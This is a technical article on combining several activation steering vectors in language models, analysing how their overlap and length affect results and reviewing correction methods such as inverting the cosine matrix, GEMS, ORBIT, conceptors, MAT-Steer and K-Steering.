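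Deng also measured how closely the final activation pointed along each vector. The cosine was 0.64 to 0.66 when a vector acted alone, but fell to between 0.38 and 0.43 for each vector when all three acted together.

Deng attributes this fall to overlap. The three vectors had pairwise cosines of 0.74 to 0.87, so their shared part accumulates while the distinctive part of each gets lost. This explains well why the three attitudes become hard to tell apart, but not why alignment with all three should drop. Using the overlaps Deng reports for layer 19, the sum of the three vectors has a cosine of 0.91 to 0.95 with each of them. Adding the other two to any one vector therefore barely changes the direction of the push, and at full strength it makes the push along each vector about 2.6 times as large. From geometry alone, alignment should stay about the same or rise. The drop of 34% to 43% suggests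 that the cause is instead in the layers in between, which were processing activations so abnormal that perplexity exceeded 120,000.

Another of Deng's experiments separates the effects of overlap and size more clearly. The instruction-tuned version of the same model solved 46 of 50 school-level maths problems without steering, but only 2 of 50 with the three vectors simply added. When Deng held the length of the attention output fixed but left the overlap in place, the model again solved 46, so overlap alone did not cause the failure. Overlap did still blur the behaviours, as the strongest of the three attitudes overwhelmed the others in free writing.

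But holding the length fixed was not enough by itself. When Deng applied the same constraint to the full output of each layer instead of the attention output, the model was back to 2 of 50. Deng attributes this to disturbance of the MLPs, which hold much of the model's factual knowledge. A simpler explanation may be that the full output carries everything accumulated so far and is usually much longer than one attention step's contribution, so changing it by the same proportion is a far bigger intervention.

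### Direction and length

Adding a vector to an activation changes the activation's direction and length, and a single strength α controls both changes. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separated the two in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The experiments used one vector at one layer, three quarters of the way through each model, and datasets on truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment.

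They first trained simple classifiers to detect concepts from the model's activations. Classifiers trained on activations rescaled to length one did almost as well as those trained on the original activations, while classifiers given only the length did little better than chance. The information about these concepts is therefore in the direction of the activations.

Even vectors at right angles weaken each other, because each added vector leaves the others with a smaller share of the total. Suppose that each vector is as long as the original activation and at right angles to it and to the others. With one vector, the steered activation has a cosine of 1/√2 = 0.71 with that vector. With two, the cosine with each is 1/√3 = 0.58, and with three it is 0.50. The effect is much smaller for short vectors. If each is only a fifth as long as the activation, adding a second lowers the cosine only from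 0.196 to 0.192. This may partly explain why the gentler steering by Feng and colleagues combined better than the stronger steering by Zeng and colleagues.

If direction carries the concept, it seems natural to turn the activation towards the steering vector and keep its length exactly as it was. Aparin and Gaintseva found that this can backfire. They used the formula

h' = β r (γ s + √(1 − γ²) u)

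where r is the original length, s is the steering vector, u is the direction of everything else in the activation, γ is the cosine they want to reach and β rescales the result. At γ = 0.7, with the length preserved (β = 1), the rest of the activation shrinks to √(1 − 0.49) = 0.71 of the original length. Letting the total length grow by 20% (β = 1.2) improved perplexity by a factor of roughly 1.8, and scores on the steered concept stayed within about 2.5 percentage points. Adding just enough of the vector to reach the same angle, without any rescaling, was also more stable than preserving the length, and it did less damage to general knowledge.

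Making an activation longer may help by damping later layers' reaction to an unusual input. Each layer rescales its input, so multiplying the whole activation by 1.2 leaves the next layer's rescaled input unchanged, but that layer's output then shifts the longer activation less when it is added back. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest instead that a longer activation has more room for the other information the model needs, which the rescaling makes doubtful.

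Their result need not conflict with Deng's, where fixing the length was essential, because the increases in length are very different. A 20% increase at a single layer is harmless or helpful, while an increase to 3.4 times the original length, built up over twelve layers, accompanies total collapse. The added length may also be partly a symptom of a change in the activation's direction. If the pushes are at right angles to the original activation, one that has grown to 3.4 times its original length has also turned by about 73 degrees, and shrinking it afterwards does not turn it back. Consistent with this, Aparin and Gaintseva found that ordinary steering behaved much the same whether or not they restored the original length afterwards.

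Their analysis also explains why α is hard to set. The same α rotates a short activation further than a long one, and activation lengths vary between tokens, especially in Gemma models. A combined strength that is moderate on average can therefore be too high for some tokens in the same reply.

### A response that does not add up

Even a small sum of vectors at right angles can have an unexpected effect, because the later layers are nonlinear. Suppose that v_A and v_B have length one and are at right angles, and that a neuron in a later layer adds up the movement along both, subtracts a threshold of 1.5 and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Either vector alone gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the neuron outputs zero. Together they give 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the neuron switches on. If that neuron triggers a third behaviour, the combination will produce it, and testing A or B alone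 at that strength would not have revealed this. The neuron also switches on when A is added alone at double strength, so increasing a vector's strength can produce a different behaviour instead of more of the same one.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, demonstrates both effects in common language models. The hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Hewitt tests two claims that often go with it: that a combination of concepts corresponds to the sum of their directions, and that a longer vector in the same direction means a more intense version of the same concept.

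Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model well towards a different task, such as replying with negative sentiment. Their sum steered it towards a third, unrelated task. Hewitt also trained a single direction to steer the model towards four tasks, each at a different strength. At each strength, the model did the corresponding task and not the other three.

Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, adjusting their entries step by step until the model behaved as required, whereas the standard method averages activations. Hewitt rejects the objection that such a search can find artificial vectors, which correspond to nothing the model uses and so reveal little about the averaged vectors that most people add together. Hewitt argues that trained vectors generally steer better and damage the text less, and that the mean of many activations in a space with thousands of dimensions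 is a strange object too. Hewitt asks anyone who considers some vectors natural and others not to define the difference and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, but allows that such a definition may exist.

Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* gives some support to the view that there is no special reason to consider standard steering vectors natural. Shukla tested a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features that ideally each stand for one concept. If a steering vector encodes its intended concept, the matching feature should be prominent when the autoencoder breaks the vector down. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers, the matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, no better than chance. However, the test depends on the autoencoder having found the right features,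 so the problem could be with the features, the vectors or both.

Hewitt's reply addresses the claim that averaged vectors are special in principle. A deployer needs to know how often they fail in practice, and Hewitt's two examples can't show that because they were constructed to break the rule. They are compatible with the near-perfect addition that Feng and colleagues measured. A nonlinear network can still respond almost linearly to small pushes in many directions, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly. But the experiments do show that the arithmetic alone is not enough to infer that adding two working vectors will produce the effects of both.

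Vectors from the standard recipe also show evidence of non-linearity. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. Steering was much more reliable for some behaviours than for others, especially where the pairs of examples all differed in a similar direction and where the examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. If a vector has erratic effects on its own, combining it with others would pass those effects on even if the vectors added perfectly.

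### Different vectors with the same effect

Overlap is not a useful warning sign when a behaviour has no single direction to measure, which is often the case. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt and found that they pointed in distinctly different directions but worked about equally well. The overlap between an honesty vector and a style vector therefore depends partly on how the developer worded the examples.

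*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in two models and for five traits, adding a component at right angles to a steering vector did not meaningfully change the vector's effect on behaviour. Steering still worked in these experiments, but the model's behaviour, even across a wide range of prompts, was not enough to identify any one direction as the trait's own.

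In one extreme case, an optimiser started from a vector that made a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen chat model answer in code and found roughly 800 more that did much the same, all at right angles to the original and to each other. These vectors were considerably longer than the original, and the ones tested after being shortened to the original's length had no effect.

The 800 orthogonal vectors may all contain a little of a single underlying "code" direction. The squared cosines between one direction and any set of mutually orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, so if all 800 share the direction equally, each can have a cosine of at most about 0.035 with it. The vectors would have to be long to push the model noticeably along that direction, and they were. They may instead be artefacts of the search that produce the same output by pushing the model into states it never enters on ordinary text.

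The same vectors also show that a loss of length can easily be mistaken for a failure of addition. The average of the first 20 did not make the model write code. Averaging n orthogonal vectors of equal length divides the length by √n, which is about 4.5 for 20 vectors, and each vector had failed on its own when shortened by less than that. Averages rescaled to make up for the lost length did produce code.

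### What a low cosine guarantees

If two vectors are at right angles, adding the second does not change how far the first moves the activation along its own direction. If they are also equally long, their sum is √2 times as long as either one, whereas two parallel vectors would double the length. Both results are exact, but they apply only at the layer where the developer measured the cosine between the vectors.

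The angle between two vectors at one layer does not necessarily hold at other layers. *ORBIT* found that the vectors for the same pair of attributes could be almost at right angles at one layer and strongly opposed at another. Vectors that overlap little at the chosen layer may therefore still interfere more at later layers.

A low cosine between two vectors also doesn't predict how they will affect the text. Two vectors at right angles can produce the same behaviour, as the 800 code vectors did, or together cross a threshold that neither reaches alone. A large second vector dilutes the first at any angle. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore measures the effect of steering one behaviour on another separately from their cosine, directly steering one and scoring the other.

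A high cosine is more informative than a low one. It means that equal positive weights will push harder than intended, and that the developer cannot adjust the two directions independently at that layer without changing the weights to compensate, for example by inverting G. Calculating the cosine takes little compute because it needs no generated text, so developers can use it to find pairs that need correcting before they run any tests. A pair with a low cosine still needs a test for interactions in the generated text.

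## Correcting overlap and size without training

Several methods correct the overlap and length of added steering vectors by formula, with no training beyond collecting the usual contrasting examples.

### Cancelling the overlap

A request w moves the activation by Gw along the steering vectors, where G is the matrix of their cosines. Pan and colleagues cancel the leak by replacing w with G⁻¹w, so that the movement becomes GG⁻¹w = w. The procedure is short:

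1. Rescale the K vectors to length one and calculate their cosines to get G.
2. Invert G once.
3. For each request w, calculate the corrected weights α = G⁻¹w.
4. Add α_1 v_1 + … + α_K v_K to the residual stream, as in ordinary steering.

For the pair with an overlap of 0.7, a request for the first behaviour alone, (1, 0), becomes (1/0.51, −0.7/0.51) = (1.96, −1.37). The deployer therefore adds almost twice the requested amount of the first vector and subtracts 1.37 times the second. The resulting movement is 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 = 1 along the first vector and 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 = 0 along the second, as requested.

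When only one behaviour is requested, the correction lengthens the push. With an overlap of ρ, its length grows from 1 to 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.40 at an overlap of 0.7 and 2.29 at 0.9. At 0.9, the weights are 5.26 and −4.74, so the two vectors mostly cancel, leaving an enlarged version of the small difference between them. That difference may be largely noise if the vectors come from few examples. When both behaviours are requested, the correction shortens the push. At an overlap of 0.7, the weights change from (1, 1) to (0.59, 0.59), and the length falls from 1.84 to 1.08.

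Inverting a matrix with one row per behaviour takes almost no compute, and generation is no slower than with plain addition. A developer can protect a behaviour by including its vector with a requested weight of zero. However, the formula protects only behaviours whose vectors are included, and only along those vectors.

### The test on climate questions

Pan and colleagues measure selectivity with the net steering effect, which is the share of comparisons in which the steered reply emphasises the target value more than an unsteered reply does, minus the average of the same share for the other values. When Llama 3.2 3B answered 200 climate questions, the correction raised this effect from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points for the set of vectors that overlapped most. It also roughly doubled the effect for the two other sets of vectors built from contrasting prompts. Placing each value's vector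 at a different layer, without any correction, gave an effect of 1.5 points.

Most of the improvement came from the share for the other values, which fell from 49.4% to 42.9%, while the target share rose only from 55.2% to 56.8%. Since 50% means no change, the corrected replies put less emphasis on the other values than unsteered replies did. This improves the net steering effect, but a company that wants its style vector to leave honesty alone would count a fall in honesty as spillover. Part of the fall may be unavoidable in replies of at most 256 tokens, because writing more about one value leaves less room for the others.

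Human raters showed a different pattern in a sample of 240 comparisons. On the target value, they picked the steered reply 33% of the time with the correction and 15% without it. On the other values, they picked it 14% of the time with the correction and 12% without it. These figures count ties as not picking the steered reply, so they are not directly comparable with the automated ones, but they support a real gain on the target value.

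Some of the correction's headline gain over plain addition may come from steering harder. Both methods ran at a nominal strength of 26, but the published cosines imply that the corrected push was 1.3 to 2.2 times as long, depending on the target, unless a later step rescaled it. In a smaller test of several strengths on 20 questions, plain addition at strength 45 had a net effect of 11.7 points, against 10.4 for the correction at 26. Those two settings push about equally hard on average. With so few questions, differences of 10 points can be noise, so the test does not refute the method. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the corrected pushes for social justice and future ethics were about equally long but scored 23.2 and 2.7.

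The extra length did little harm to the writing. Median perplexity rose from 2.36 with plain addition to 2.55 with the correction, and fluency ratings stayed at about 4 out of 5.

Gains were smaller on other models, ranging from 0.4 to 4.4 points on Llama 3.1 8B, across two reported analyses, and from 2.5 to 4.7 on Qwen 2.5 7B. The correction mattered more when Pan and colleagues split the four climate values into eight. Plain addition then scored −3.5, meaning the other values rose more than the target, while the correction scored 9.0. In the main test, a simple instruction to emphasise the target value scored 16.9 and the correction scored 14.0, a difference that could be due to chance.

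For requests that combined two values, the correction helped when the two vectors overlapped by 0.54 to 0.62 but not when they overlapped by 0.76 or more. For social justice and future ethics, which overlapped by 0.87, plain addition scored 15.5 and the correction only 3.5.

The weights for another losing pair suggest why. With the published cosines, the correction turns a request for half technology and half future ethics into weights of about 1.1 and 1.8 for those two values, −0.5 for accuracy and −2.1 for social justice. The largest weight is on social justice, which the deployer wanted to leave alone. Because social justice closely resembles future ethics, subtracting it probably also removes much of what makes the future-ethics vector work.

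Pan and colleagues propose softening the correction by inverting G + βI instead of G, where I is the identity matrix and β is a small positive number. When the request is for social justice alone, β = 0.1 cuts the size of the weights from 5.86 to 3.33, but movement along the target also falls from 1 to 0.72, and a leak of 0.17 onto future ethics reappears. They have not tested whether this improves the replies.

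The classifier vectors, or probe directions, barely overlap, but they steer weakly. They are nearly at right angles, so correcting them brings no benefit. Pan and colleagues call them causally inert, meaning that they detect a value but cannot steer towards it. That is too strong, because although their net effect was only 0.1 points on the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 5.8 on the smaller model, level with the uncorrected prompt-based vectors.

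### Orthogonalizing with a fixed length

The inverse of G controls overlap but lets the push grow. Deng's method, GEMS, fixes the length as well. It grew out of the experiments in which adding the empathy, accountability and minimalism vectors at twelve layers made the model collapse. At each of those layers, and for each token the model generates, GEMS takes the attention output a, with length n, and changes its direction:

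1. Calculate the direction of the attention output, u = a/n.
2. Take the first steering vector, subtract the part that lies along u, and rescale the remainder to length one. Call the result e_1.
3. Take each further vector in turn, subtract the parts that lie along u and along every earlier e, and rescale the remainder. This is Gram-Schmidt orthogonalization.
4. Form n(w_0 u + w_1 e_1 + w_2 e_2 + w_3 e_3), choosing w_0 so that the squares of all the weights add up to one. Because the directions are at right angles, the result has length n again.
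5. Blend this with the original output, with full weight at layer 14 and less towards layers 9 and 20, and restore the length to n.

The method adds less than 0.05% to a layer's computation. The table shows Deng's tests with parts of the method removed. The maths problems are the same 50 from GSM8K as before, and perplexity is again measured for the base model on encyclopedia text.

| Version | Maths problems solved | Perplexity |
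|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46 of 50 (92%) | 14.82 |
| Full GEMS | 49 of 50 (98%) | 15.15 |
| Without orthogonalization | 46 of 50 (92%) | 15.49 |
| Same strength at every layer | 48 of 50 (96%) | 16.08 |
| Applied to the full layer output | 2 of 50 (4%) | not reported |
| Plain addition | 2 of 50 (4%) | 25,173 |

The gap between 98% and 92% amounts to only three problems, so it is not evidence that steering improves arithmetic. The other rows fit the earlier diagnosis that the collapse is caused more by excess length than by overlap.

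Accuracy can also survive because the intervention is weak. The three weights in these tests were 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04, which makes w_0 equal to 0.989, so GEMS turned each attention output by less than 9 degrees. Plain addition was also fairly mild at low strength. In a separate test, it raised perplexity from 15.0 to only 22.0 at a strength of 0.05, but to 9,091 at 0.2. The perplexity of 25,173 in the table is higher still, well within the range where the model breaks down.

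The difference between 98% and 4% therefore comes largely from comparing a gentle intervention with a destructive one. A fairer test would weaken plain addition until both methods changed the model's attitudes by the same amount, and then compare the maths scores. Deng did not do this.

The evidence that GEMS steers the model is weaker than the evidence that it preserves the model. Deng identified the words that each of six vectors made more likely on its own, then checked whether those words also became more likely with three vectors active at once. They did in 77% of prompts on average, compared with about 48% for random vectors. Sample texts also change in plausible ways. For example, a memo about a failed project goes from blaming funding to accepting responsibility. However, no judge scored the attitudes, so it is unclear how strong the effects are.

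Gram-Schmidt also treats the vectors unequally. With an overlap of 0.7, and ignoring u, the first vector stays as it is, and the second becomes

e_2 = (v_2 − 0.7 v_1)/0.71

Adding e_1 and e_2 with equal weight w moves the activation by w along v_1 but by 0.7w + 0.71w = 1.41w along v_2. This is because e_1 still adds 0.7w along v_2, while e_2 no longer adds anything along v_1. Reversing the order of the vectors swaps the two totals, so the order in which the developer lists them matters even though the model receives both at once.

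The later vector also loses everything it shared with the earlier one. In this example, e_2 has a cosine of only 0.71 with the original v_2. With Deng's overlaps at layer 19, accountability would have a cosine of about 0.53 with its original vector once the part it shares with empathy is removed. Minimalism, in third place, would have about 0.58. If the shared part produced most of the behaviour, the rescaled remainder may have a different effect.

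Deng treats the sequence as an adjustable setting. In the tests, empathy came first and also had the largest weight, so the results cannot separate the advantage of position from that of weight. Orthogonalized steering moved the model's activations at layer 22 by 0.72, 0.41 and 0.30 along the three orthogonal directions, compared with 1.31, 0.29 and 0.27 without orthogonalization. The shifts along the two weaker directions were larger with orthogonalization. But they were measured along directions with the overlap removed, so we cannot conclude from them that the original attitudes were expressed equally well in the text.

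Orthogonalizing without limiting length did not prevent large losses in the pairs of writing styles that Subbiah and colleagues tested.

### One rotation in a shared subspace

*ORBIT* also tries to preserve length, but it rotates the activation towards all the target behaviours in one step. Before generation, a developer finds two axes for each behaviour. One is its steering vector, rescaled to length one (b_k), and the other is the main direction in which the differences between example pairs vary around it. All these axes together span a small subspace, usually with four dimensions for two behaviours. The method then does the following for each token the model generates, before the attention step and before the MLP in every layer:

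1. Measure how far the activation h points away from each behaviour, g_k = max(0, −h · b_k). If it already points towards a behaviour, g_k is zero.
2. Add up g_1 b_1 + … + g_K b_K and rescale the sum to length one. This is the target direction t. If every g_k is zero, leave the token alone.
3. Split h into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it.
4. Turn the inside part to point along t, keep its length, and add the outside part back unchanged.

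Suppose two behaviours have axes at right angles and the inside part of the activation is (−3, −4), which points away from both. The target direction is (0.6, 0.8), so the inside part becomes (3, 4). Its length is still 5, but it now points towards both.

If the inside part is (3, −4) instead, only the second behaviour is active, and the result is (0, 5). The rotation has erased the existing movement towards the first behaviour. The same step can restore it at the next layer only if the activation becomes negative along the first behaviour's direction, because g_k is otherwise zero. The target direction is also still a weighted sum of the steering vectors, so the rotation does not undo their overlap as the inverse of G does.

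*ORBIT* compares the method with plain addition and with K-Steering, which follows the gradients of a trained classifier. The paper retunes the strength for every combination, which makes the comparison fairer to plain addition than most. The table gives the average score, on a scale of 0 to 10, for pairs of behaviours, either conversational tones or personality traits such as deception, humour and empathy.

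| Model and behaviours | Unsteered | Plain addition | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, tones | 5.06 | 5.72 | 4.91 | 5.94 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, tones | 5.07 | 6.00 | 5.05 | 6.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tones | 4.98 | 5.67 | 4.90 | 6.09 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, traits | 1.76 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 4.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, traits | 1.66 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 3.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, traits | 1.69 | 2.27 | 1.82 | 3.36 |

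ORBIT outperformed plain addition modestly on tones and by a large margin on traits, and its coherence was slightly higher in every row. With three behaviours at once, it still did better on traits, but plain addition matched or slightly outperformed it on tones in the two larger models. The averages also hide failures in individual replies. Across the six rows, ORBIT improved between 53% and 81% of the targeted behaviours, so one of the two behaviours in a pair often failed to improve.

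Much of the gain on traits seems to come from an optional boost rather than from rotation. After the rotation, the boost adds a multiple of each behaviour's original vector, again only where the activation points away from that behaviour. This is ordinary addition with a variable strength, and it no longer preserves length. In a test on all pairs of traits with Qwen, rotation without the boost scored 2.43, compared with 2.13 for no steering (plain addition at zero strength). The standard boost raised the score to 3.51. Doubling the boost raised it to 4.12, but coherence fell from 82 to 57.

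Rotation without the boost also had small effects on another dataset. Replies became somewhat shorter and slightly more coherent, while helpfulness stayed the same. The better explanation for the large gains may therefore be that ORBIT adds vectors at every layer and varies the dose by token, while plain addition used fewer layers and a constant dose.

ORBIT's joint rotation does remove the problem of choosing which behaviour to rotate for first. Rotating for one behaviour and then the other gave an empathy score of 6.75 when the empathy rotation came first, the same as without steering, and 7.31 when it came last. Neither order noticeably increased sycophancy, the other target behaviour. ORBIT raised empathy to 8.75 and sycophancy from 1.94 to 3.44.

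### Conceptors

An earlier approach replaced steering vectors with matrices. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, described a behaviour by the whole cloud of activations that its examples produce, instead of by the average. They collect the activations as the rows of a matrix X, calculate R = XᵀX/n for n examples, and form the conceptor

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

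where the aperture a sets how much passes through. During generation they replace h with βCh, where β is an overall scale. The conceptor shrinks each direction according to how strongly the examples use it. With a = 1, a direction with a strength of 9 in R keeps 9/10 of its size, one with a strength of 1 keeps half, and one with a strength of 0.1 keeps about 9%.

Conceptors combine through versions of the logical operations NOT, OR and AND. NOT C is I − C, which passes what C blocks. OR adds the two R matrices, as though the examples had come from one collection. For goals that should hold together, Postmus and Abreu use AND:

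C_1 AND C_2 = (C_1⁻¹ + C_2⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

If one conceptor keeps 0.9 of a shared direction and the other keeps 0.5, combining them with AND keeps 0.47. If the second keeps only 0.1, the combination keeps 0.099. AND therefore passes mainly the directions that both behaviours use, and the order of the conceptors doesn't affect the result.

Steering vectors are easiest to add when they are at right angles, but two conceptors that pass entirely different directions leave almost nothing when combined with AND. The method therefore depends on activations for different tasks having a good deal in common, which is plausible because conceptors use the raw activations instead of differences between contrasting examples.

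Postmus and Abreu tested combinations on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with three pairs of simple word tasks, such as translating a word into French and giving its antonym. The combined conceptor was more accurate than the average of the two steering vectors on all three pairs. On the French antonym task, it was also more accurate than a steering vector built directly from examples of the combined task. They tuned each method's settings at every layer, so the shorter length of an averaged vector does not explain the difference.

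Producing the right single word is a much narrower goal than keeping a tone throughout a reply. Pan and colleagues tested conceptors in 211 configurations on Llama 3.1 8B, and none raised the emphasis on climate values. The best lowered it by 0.17 points on a 10-point scale, and strong settings produced repetitive or incoherent text. They explain that projection removes information from the activation instead of redirecting it. But simply adding classifier vectors also lowered the emphasis, by 0.14 points, in the same trial, so the scoring may have been too coarse to detect success by either method.

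Conceptors also take the most memory and computation of these corrections. A matrix for activations with 4,096 entries takes 67 megabytes per layer, and the time to calculate it grows with the cube of the number of activation entries. A developer can merge the matrix into the weights the model applies next to avoid slowing generation, but this makes the correction harder to switch off.

### Separate directions, connected behaviours

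The methods correct different things, and none has a head-to-head test against all the others.

| Method | Overlap | Length of the push | Does sequence matter? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse of G | Cancels it exactly at one layer | Grows with overlap when only one behaviour is wanted | No | Fails when wanted behaviours overlap heavily |
| GEMS | Removes it from later vectors only | Fixed | Yes | Tested only with a weak push |
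| ORBIT | Leaves it in the target direction | Fixed without the boost | No | Most of the gain may come from the boost |
| Conceptors with AND | Keeps what the behaviours share | Shrinks, then rescaled | No | Combinations tested only on word tasks |

For a few moderately overlapping vectors, inverting G takes the least effort to try, and the deployer can inspect the weights beforehand. Large weights of opposite sign indicate that the result will depend on small differences between the vectors. When several layers are involved, the evidence is stronger for limiting the length than for any particular way of removing overlap.

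Even after a perfect correction of the vectors, steering towards one behaviour may still affect another, because later layers can respond to directions other than the steering vectors. If two vectors are already at right angles, G is the identity matrix and its inverse changes nothing, even when steering towards one behaviour also produces the other. In the climate test, the correction set the movement along the other values' vectors to zero, but the emphasis on those values in the replies still changed.

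A more direct remedy would be to invert a matrix of measured effects on behaviour instead of a matrix of cosines. Pan and colleagues tried this by slightly raising and lowering the strength of each vector and scoring the replies on every value. The scores changed by about 0.01 points on a 10-point scale, and the target value's score changed no more than the others. The standard deviation of the changes across questions was almost twelve times their mean. After rescaling, the weights calculated from these changes were all positive and fairly similar, so using them would mean adding every vector at a similar strength.

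One fixed matrix does not describe how the model responds to a push large enough to be useful. Effects were roughly proportional to strength only when the push was less than 1% of the activation's length, which was too weak to change the replies measurably. Useful steering needed a push of about 15%.

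## Learning when and how strongly each intervention should act

Most formula-based corrections set the steering directions in advance and then apply them with equal strength to every input. An honesty vector acts as strongly on a request for a poem as on a medical question, so it can interfere with other vectors even on inputs that don't need it. Several methods instead use training data to learn when to apply each intervention and how strongly. These methods take more work to set up, and some need retraining whenever the deployer adds a behaviour.

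### A gate for every token

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, introduced MAT-Steer, which learns a steering vector θ_t and a gate G_t for each behaviour t. The gate is a small classifier that turns the activation a of a single token into a number between 0 and 1:

G_t(a) = σ(w_t · a + b_t), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

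Training sets w_t and b_t. The method then adds every vector in proportion to its gate,

a' = a + G_1(a) θ_1 + … + G_T(a) θ_T

and rescales the result to the original length of a. It does this at one layer, for the tokens in the user's question.

A model steered only towards helpfulness may accept the premise of the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?", and one steered only away from bias may decline to answer. If the sum inside σ at the token "harmed" is 2.2 for the bias gate and −2.2 for the helpfulness gate, the gates are 0.90 and 0.10, so the token receives nine tenths of the bias vector and one tenth of the helpfulness vector. If both vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other and to an activation of length 5, the activation's new length is 5.08, and rescaling it to 5 shrinks everything by less than 2%. At the token "the", both sums might be −4, which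 would make both gates about 0.02 and barely change the activation. A gate of this form never reaches zero, so several vectors always act on a token, but most act very weakly.

The training objective has four terms:

L = L_align + λ_pos L_pos + λ_sparse L_sparse + λ_orth L_orth

- L_align measures the distance between the steered activations of bad examples and the unsteered activations of good ones. It compares the whole distributions, including their spread, so it does not need a good and a bad reply to the same prompt.
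- L_pos adds up the squared gate values on good examples, which keeps a gate closed where the model already behaves well.
- L_sparse adds up the gate values on bad examples, so a gate opens there only as far as the improvement in alignment justifies.
- L_orth adds up the squared cosines between the vectors, which pushes them towards right angles.

L_orth ties each vector to all the others, and L_align is computed with every gate running, so adding a behaviour means retraining the whole set on data for the old behaviours as well as the new one. The set is small, though, with 8,193 trained parameters per behaviour in a model whose activations have 4,096 entries.

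On Llama 3.1 8B, MAT-Steer raised multiple-choice accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9% on a truthfulness benchmark, from 48.1% to 57.6% on toxicity and from 51.8% to 60.3% on bias. LITO, the next-best steering method overall, reached 58.6%, 54.1% and 58.1%. Each benchmark tests only one behaviour, so these scores show that three gated vectors can share a model, but not that one answer can satisfy all three goals.

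A test on open-ended replies is closer to real composition. GPT-4 scored each reply for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the reply with the higher average won. MAT-Steer beat LITO in 55.8% of comparisons and beat a method that applies the same push to every token in 71.6%. A reply can win on average while scoring worse on one of the five qualities, so some interference could go unnoticed.

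The gates seem to matter more than orthogonality. On the truthfulness benchmark, the alignment term alone gave 53.8%. Adding the sparsity penalty raised this to 56.7%, while adding the orthogonality penalty instead raised it to 54.4%. Nguyen and colleagues also report that learned gates work better than steering every token or a random selection of tokens. However, the unsteered scores in that comparison are labelled as Llama's but are identical to the scores they give elsewhere for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the comparison may mix two models.

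### Following a classifier's gradient

K-Steering, from Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, has no stored steering vectors. It trains one small neural network to recognise all the behaviours from the model's activations. During generation, it asks which small change to the current activation would most increase the network's scores for the wanted behaviours and reduce those for the unwanted ones. That direction is a gradient, and the update is

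a' = a − α∇L(a), where L(a) = −(mean score of target behaviours) + (mean score of behaviours to avoid)

The gradient depends on the current activation because the network is nonlinear. Suppose its score for "empathetic" is max(0, x) + max(0, y − 1), where x and y are two entries of the activation. At (1, 0), a small increase in x raises the score but a small increase in y does not, so the push points along (1, 0). At (1, 2), both terms are active and the push points along (1, 1). A linear classifier with the score x + y would push along (1, 1) at every activation, as an ordinary steering vector does.

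Two targets can still cancel despite the nonlinearity, because a single step towards both follows the average of their gradients. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), the average is (0, 0.5), which makes no progress on the first behaviour. Taking several smaller steps and recalculating the gradient each time can help, if the first step reaches a region where the two no longer conflict.

The same network can handle any mix of target behaviours and behaviours to avoid without retraining, but a behaviour outside its list requires new labelled examples and retraining. Each mix also needs its own intervention strength. Oozeer and colleagues found this with a 12-step search for the largest value that kept the text coherent, and they used the same search for plain steering vectors.

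The tests used two datasets built for the purpose. ToneBank has 1,184 questions that a model can answer in several tones, such as expert, casual or cautious. DebateMix has 978 debate questions and ten styles of argument, such as citing precedent or drawing an analogy. A second classifier, applied to the model's final layer, estimated the probability of each requested attribute. The table shows the average rise in that probability over the unsteered model, across three models for ToneBank and two for DebateMix. All the models have 3 or 7 billion parameters.

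| Attributes requested | ToneBank: K-Steering | ToneBank: averaged vectors | DebateMix: K-Steering | DebateMix: averaged vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Two | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Three | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

K-Steering leads in every row, though not in every model. With two tones on Mistral 7B, averaged vectors scored 0.12 and K-Steering 0.09.

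The steep fall from one tone to three is mostly an artefact of the measure. The classifier's probabilities add up to one, so three tones can average at most 0.33 each. With six tones to choose from, the largest possible average rise is 0.83 for one tone, 0.33 for two and 0.17 for three. K-Steering achieved between 40% and 47% of the possible rise in each case, which suggests that combining tones weakened it only a little.

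A bigger worry is that the test favours K-Steering, because K-Steering works by raising one classifier's score and the test judges it with another classifier of the same design. Oozeer and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4o Mini judge the text in 15 cases where the classifier had found the largest gaps. GPT-4o Mini chose K-Steering in ten of them, but it chose averaged vectors in three of the five cases with three attributes. When both methods acted on every layer, a similar judge compared them on six pairs of debate styles, each with one style to adopt and one to avoid. Each method won on two pairs, and they tied on the other two.

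*ORBIT* later compared K-Steering with the rotation method, also judging the text itself, and found that K-Steering did worse on both benchmarks and all three models. In the original study, steering towards one, two or three tones with K-Steering did not change accuracy at all on a small set of general-knowledge questions. This suggests that K-Steering has few side effects, but accuracy would also stay the same if the steering were too weak to change much.

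### Behaviours as tokens in the prompt

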